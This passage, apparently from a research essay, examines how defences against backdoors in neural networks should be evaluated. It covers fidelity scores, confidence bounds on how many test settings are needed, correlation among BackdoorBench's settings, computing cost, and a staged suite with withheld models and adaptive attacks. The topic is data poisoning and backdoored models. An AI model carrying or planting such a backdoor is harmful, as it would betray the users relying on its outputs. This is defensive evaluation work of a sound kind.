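where A is clean accuracy. If a repair cuts the ASR from 99% to 4% and accuracy from 94% to 92%, its fidelity is 0.94. Doing nothing scores 0, and a repair that removes the backdoor but leaves accuracy at 10% scores 0.11. These scores separate good from bad repairs more clearly than the defence effectiveness rate in *BackdoorBench*, which gives both of the bad results at least 0.5. But fidelity is unreliable when the attack hardly worked in the first place. A change in the ASR from 2% to 1% counts as removing half the backdoor. It also treats a repair that removes 80% of the backdoor at no cost in accuracy as equal to one that removes all of it and a fifth of the accuracy. Reese and colleagues leave it to users to decide which of these they prefer.

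A defence's average score is misleading if it leaves out the settings where the defence failed to finish. Suppose a defence runs in 40 of 60 settings, with an average ASR of 10%, and crashes or runs out of time in the other 20. An average over the completed runs would be 10%, but in the other 20 settings the defender still has the original backdoored model, with an ASR of perhaps 95%. Counting those failures at 95% raises the average to 38%. A suite should therefore list all its settings before testing starts and report a result for each one, even if the result is "did not finish".

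### How many settings are enough?

Suppose a defence works in a share p of all the settings that matter, and researchers draw n of them independently and at random. The chance that it works in all n is pⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 0.05^(1/n),

which is the lower limit, at 95% confidence, on the share of settings where a defence with a perfect record works. For n = 3, the limit is 37%. In other words, a defence that works in only 37% of settings would still pass three random tests 5% of the time, so three passes can't rule it out.

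| Settings tested, all successful | Lower limit on the share where the defence works |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

To show that a defence works in at least 95% of settings, researchers need to test it in 59 settings if it never fails, or 93 if it fails once.

The number of models needed to estimate how often a detector works does not depend on how many settings exist. Reese and colleagues estimate that the options in their February 2021 round could produce about 900 million different models, of which they analysed around 300, or 0.00003%. They consider this a serious limitation, and it is one for learning how each option affects detectors, but 300 models drawn at random would be plenty for estimating a detector's overall success rate. The harder problem is that all 900 million models belong to one round, so even a perfect result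 would apply only to models like those.

Researchers chose the usual benchmark datasets because they are public, familiar and mostly small, not by random sampling. Several are also closely related. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain the same sort of tiny photograph, and Tiny ImageNet takes its pictures from ImageNet. Developers have also built their defences on these datasets, so the 37% in the table overstates the strength of the evidence from three successes there.

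Adding more attacks and networks to the same datasets gives less evidence of generalisation than the number of settings suggests. *BackdoorBench* tests each defence in 960 settings, which combine 12 attacks, four datasets, four networks and five poisoning rates. If the settings were independent, a defence that succeeded in all of them would have a lower confidence limit of 99.7% on its success rate. But the settings share only four datasets, so the lower limit on the share of datasets where the defence works is 47%.

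Survey statisticians estimate how many independent results a correlated set is worth by dividing the number of results by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of results in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With 240 results per dataset and a correlation of 0.5, the 960 results here would be worth about eight independent ones. Nobody seems to have measured the real correlation, though the published results of these suites would probably make that possible.

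A suite could come closer to a random sample by drawing each setting separately. The organisers would make long lists of datasets, networks, triggers, poisoning rates and training methods, then pick one item from each list at random for every test. Fifty-nine settings drawn this way would cover many more datasets than a grid of 960 settings built on four datasets. The result would apply only to the range of options on the lists, but readers could see what those were.

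Requiring 59 successes out of 59 would be a mistake, because a defence that works in 99% of settings would have only a 55% chance of passing. It is fairer to report the number of successes and the lower limit on the success rate. With 55 successes out of 59, that limit would be about 85%, which might be good enough for one layer of protection among several.

### Cost and specialisation

Testing on this scale takes a lot of computing. Abad and colleagues' 170 days of computing averaged about an hour and a half per successful run. Including preparation and mistakes, the study used up a year's allowance for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. Some runs on ImageNet-1K failed because they needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory. If every new defence had to be tested on this scale, only well-funded laboratories could publish one.

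Much of this work is duplicated, however, because each team that proposes a defence reruns the same older defences against the same attacks. Abad and colleagues suggest a public, community-maintained list of baseline results so that nobody has to repeat them. Sharing backdoored models, as *BackdoorBench* does, saves more computation. TrojAI's simpler models took five to ten hours each to train on a powerful graphics processor, but any number of teams can then test repairs and detectors on the same model. Defences that act during training benefit less, because they need to train a new model every time.

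The other objection is that a defence for one application doesn't have to work everywhere. A carmaker protecting a traffic-sign classifier doesn't need the method to work on film reviews. Abad and colleagues agree that very general defences can be less effective and that specialised ones are often more reliable in industry. They recommend combining the two. TrojAI's experience also suggests that full generality is hard to achieve, since teams had to do substantial work to move a technique from images to text.

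This is a good argument against demanding success on every kind of data, but not against broad testing. The carmaker can narrow the range of test settings, for example to road signs from various countries and cameras, and to the few networks that run on its hardware. It can't narrow the range of triggers or poisoning rates, because the attacker chooses those. A specialised defence therefore needs as many tests as a general one, drawn from a smaller population of settings. Its developers also need to state that population before testing, or they could define it afterwards as the settings where the defence worked.

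### A suite in stages

Testing in stages would reduce the total computing time by eliminating weak defences early. The times below are based on Abad and colleagues' average of an hour and a half per run.

| Stage | Tests | Runs | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public screening | 6 very different settings and 6 clean models | 12 | under a day |
| Withheld test | 59 random settings and 59 clean models | 118 | about 7 days |
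| Repeats | 10 newly backdoored models in each of 5 settings | 50 | about 3 days |
| Open challenge | adaptive attacks from other teams | varies | varies |

Before the first stage, the developers would state what the defence is for and hand over the code with its hyperparameters fixed. The screening should allow one failure in the six settings. A defence that works in half of all settings would have an 11% chance of passing, while one that works in 95% would have a 97% chance. Requiring success in all six would stop more weak defences but also reject about a quarter of the good ones.

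The withheld test includes as many clean models as backdoored ones because the same formula applies to false alarms. No false alarms on 59 clean models would show that a detector's false-alarm rate is below about 5%. With only 20, the rate could still be as high as 14%.

The first three stages would take about 11 days for each defence. Running the full *BackdoorBench* grid of 960 settings once would take about 58 days at the same speed, without any clean models or repeats. These figures are rough because the average includes quick runs on handwritten digits, and a suite with many large photographs would take longer. The organisers would also have to train the withheld models, though they could reuse them for every defence they tested.

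The open challenge is the hardest stage to organise, since it depends on people willing to spend weeks breaking someone else's method. It would make sense to hold it last, when only a few defences are left. Researchers already publish many attacks, so enough of them might volunteer if they received credit for defeating a listed defence.

An independent organisation would have to run the withheld test and keep its contents secret, as NIST did for TrojAI. It would eventually have to release the models so that other researchers could check the results. By then it would need a new set ready, with datasets and architectures that did not appear in the released one.
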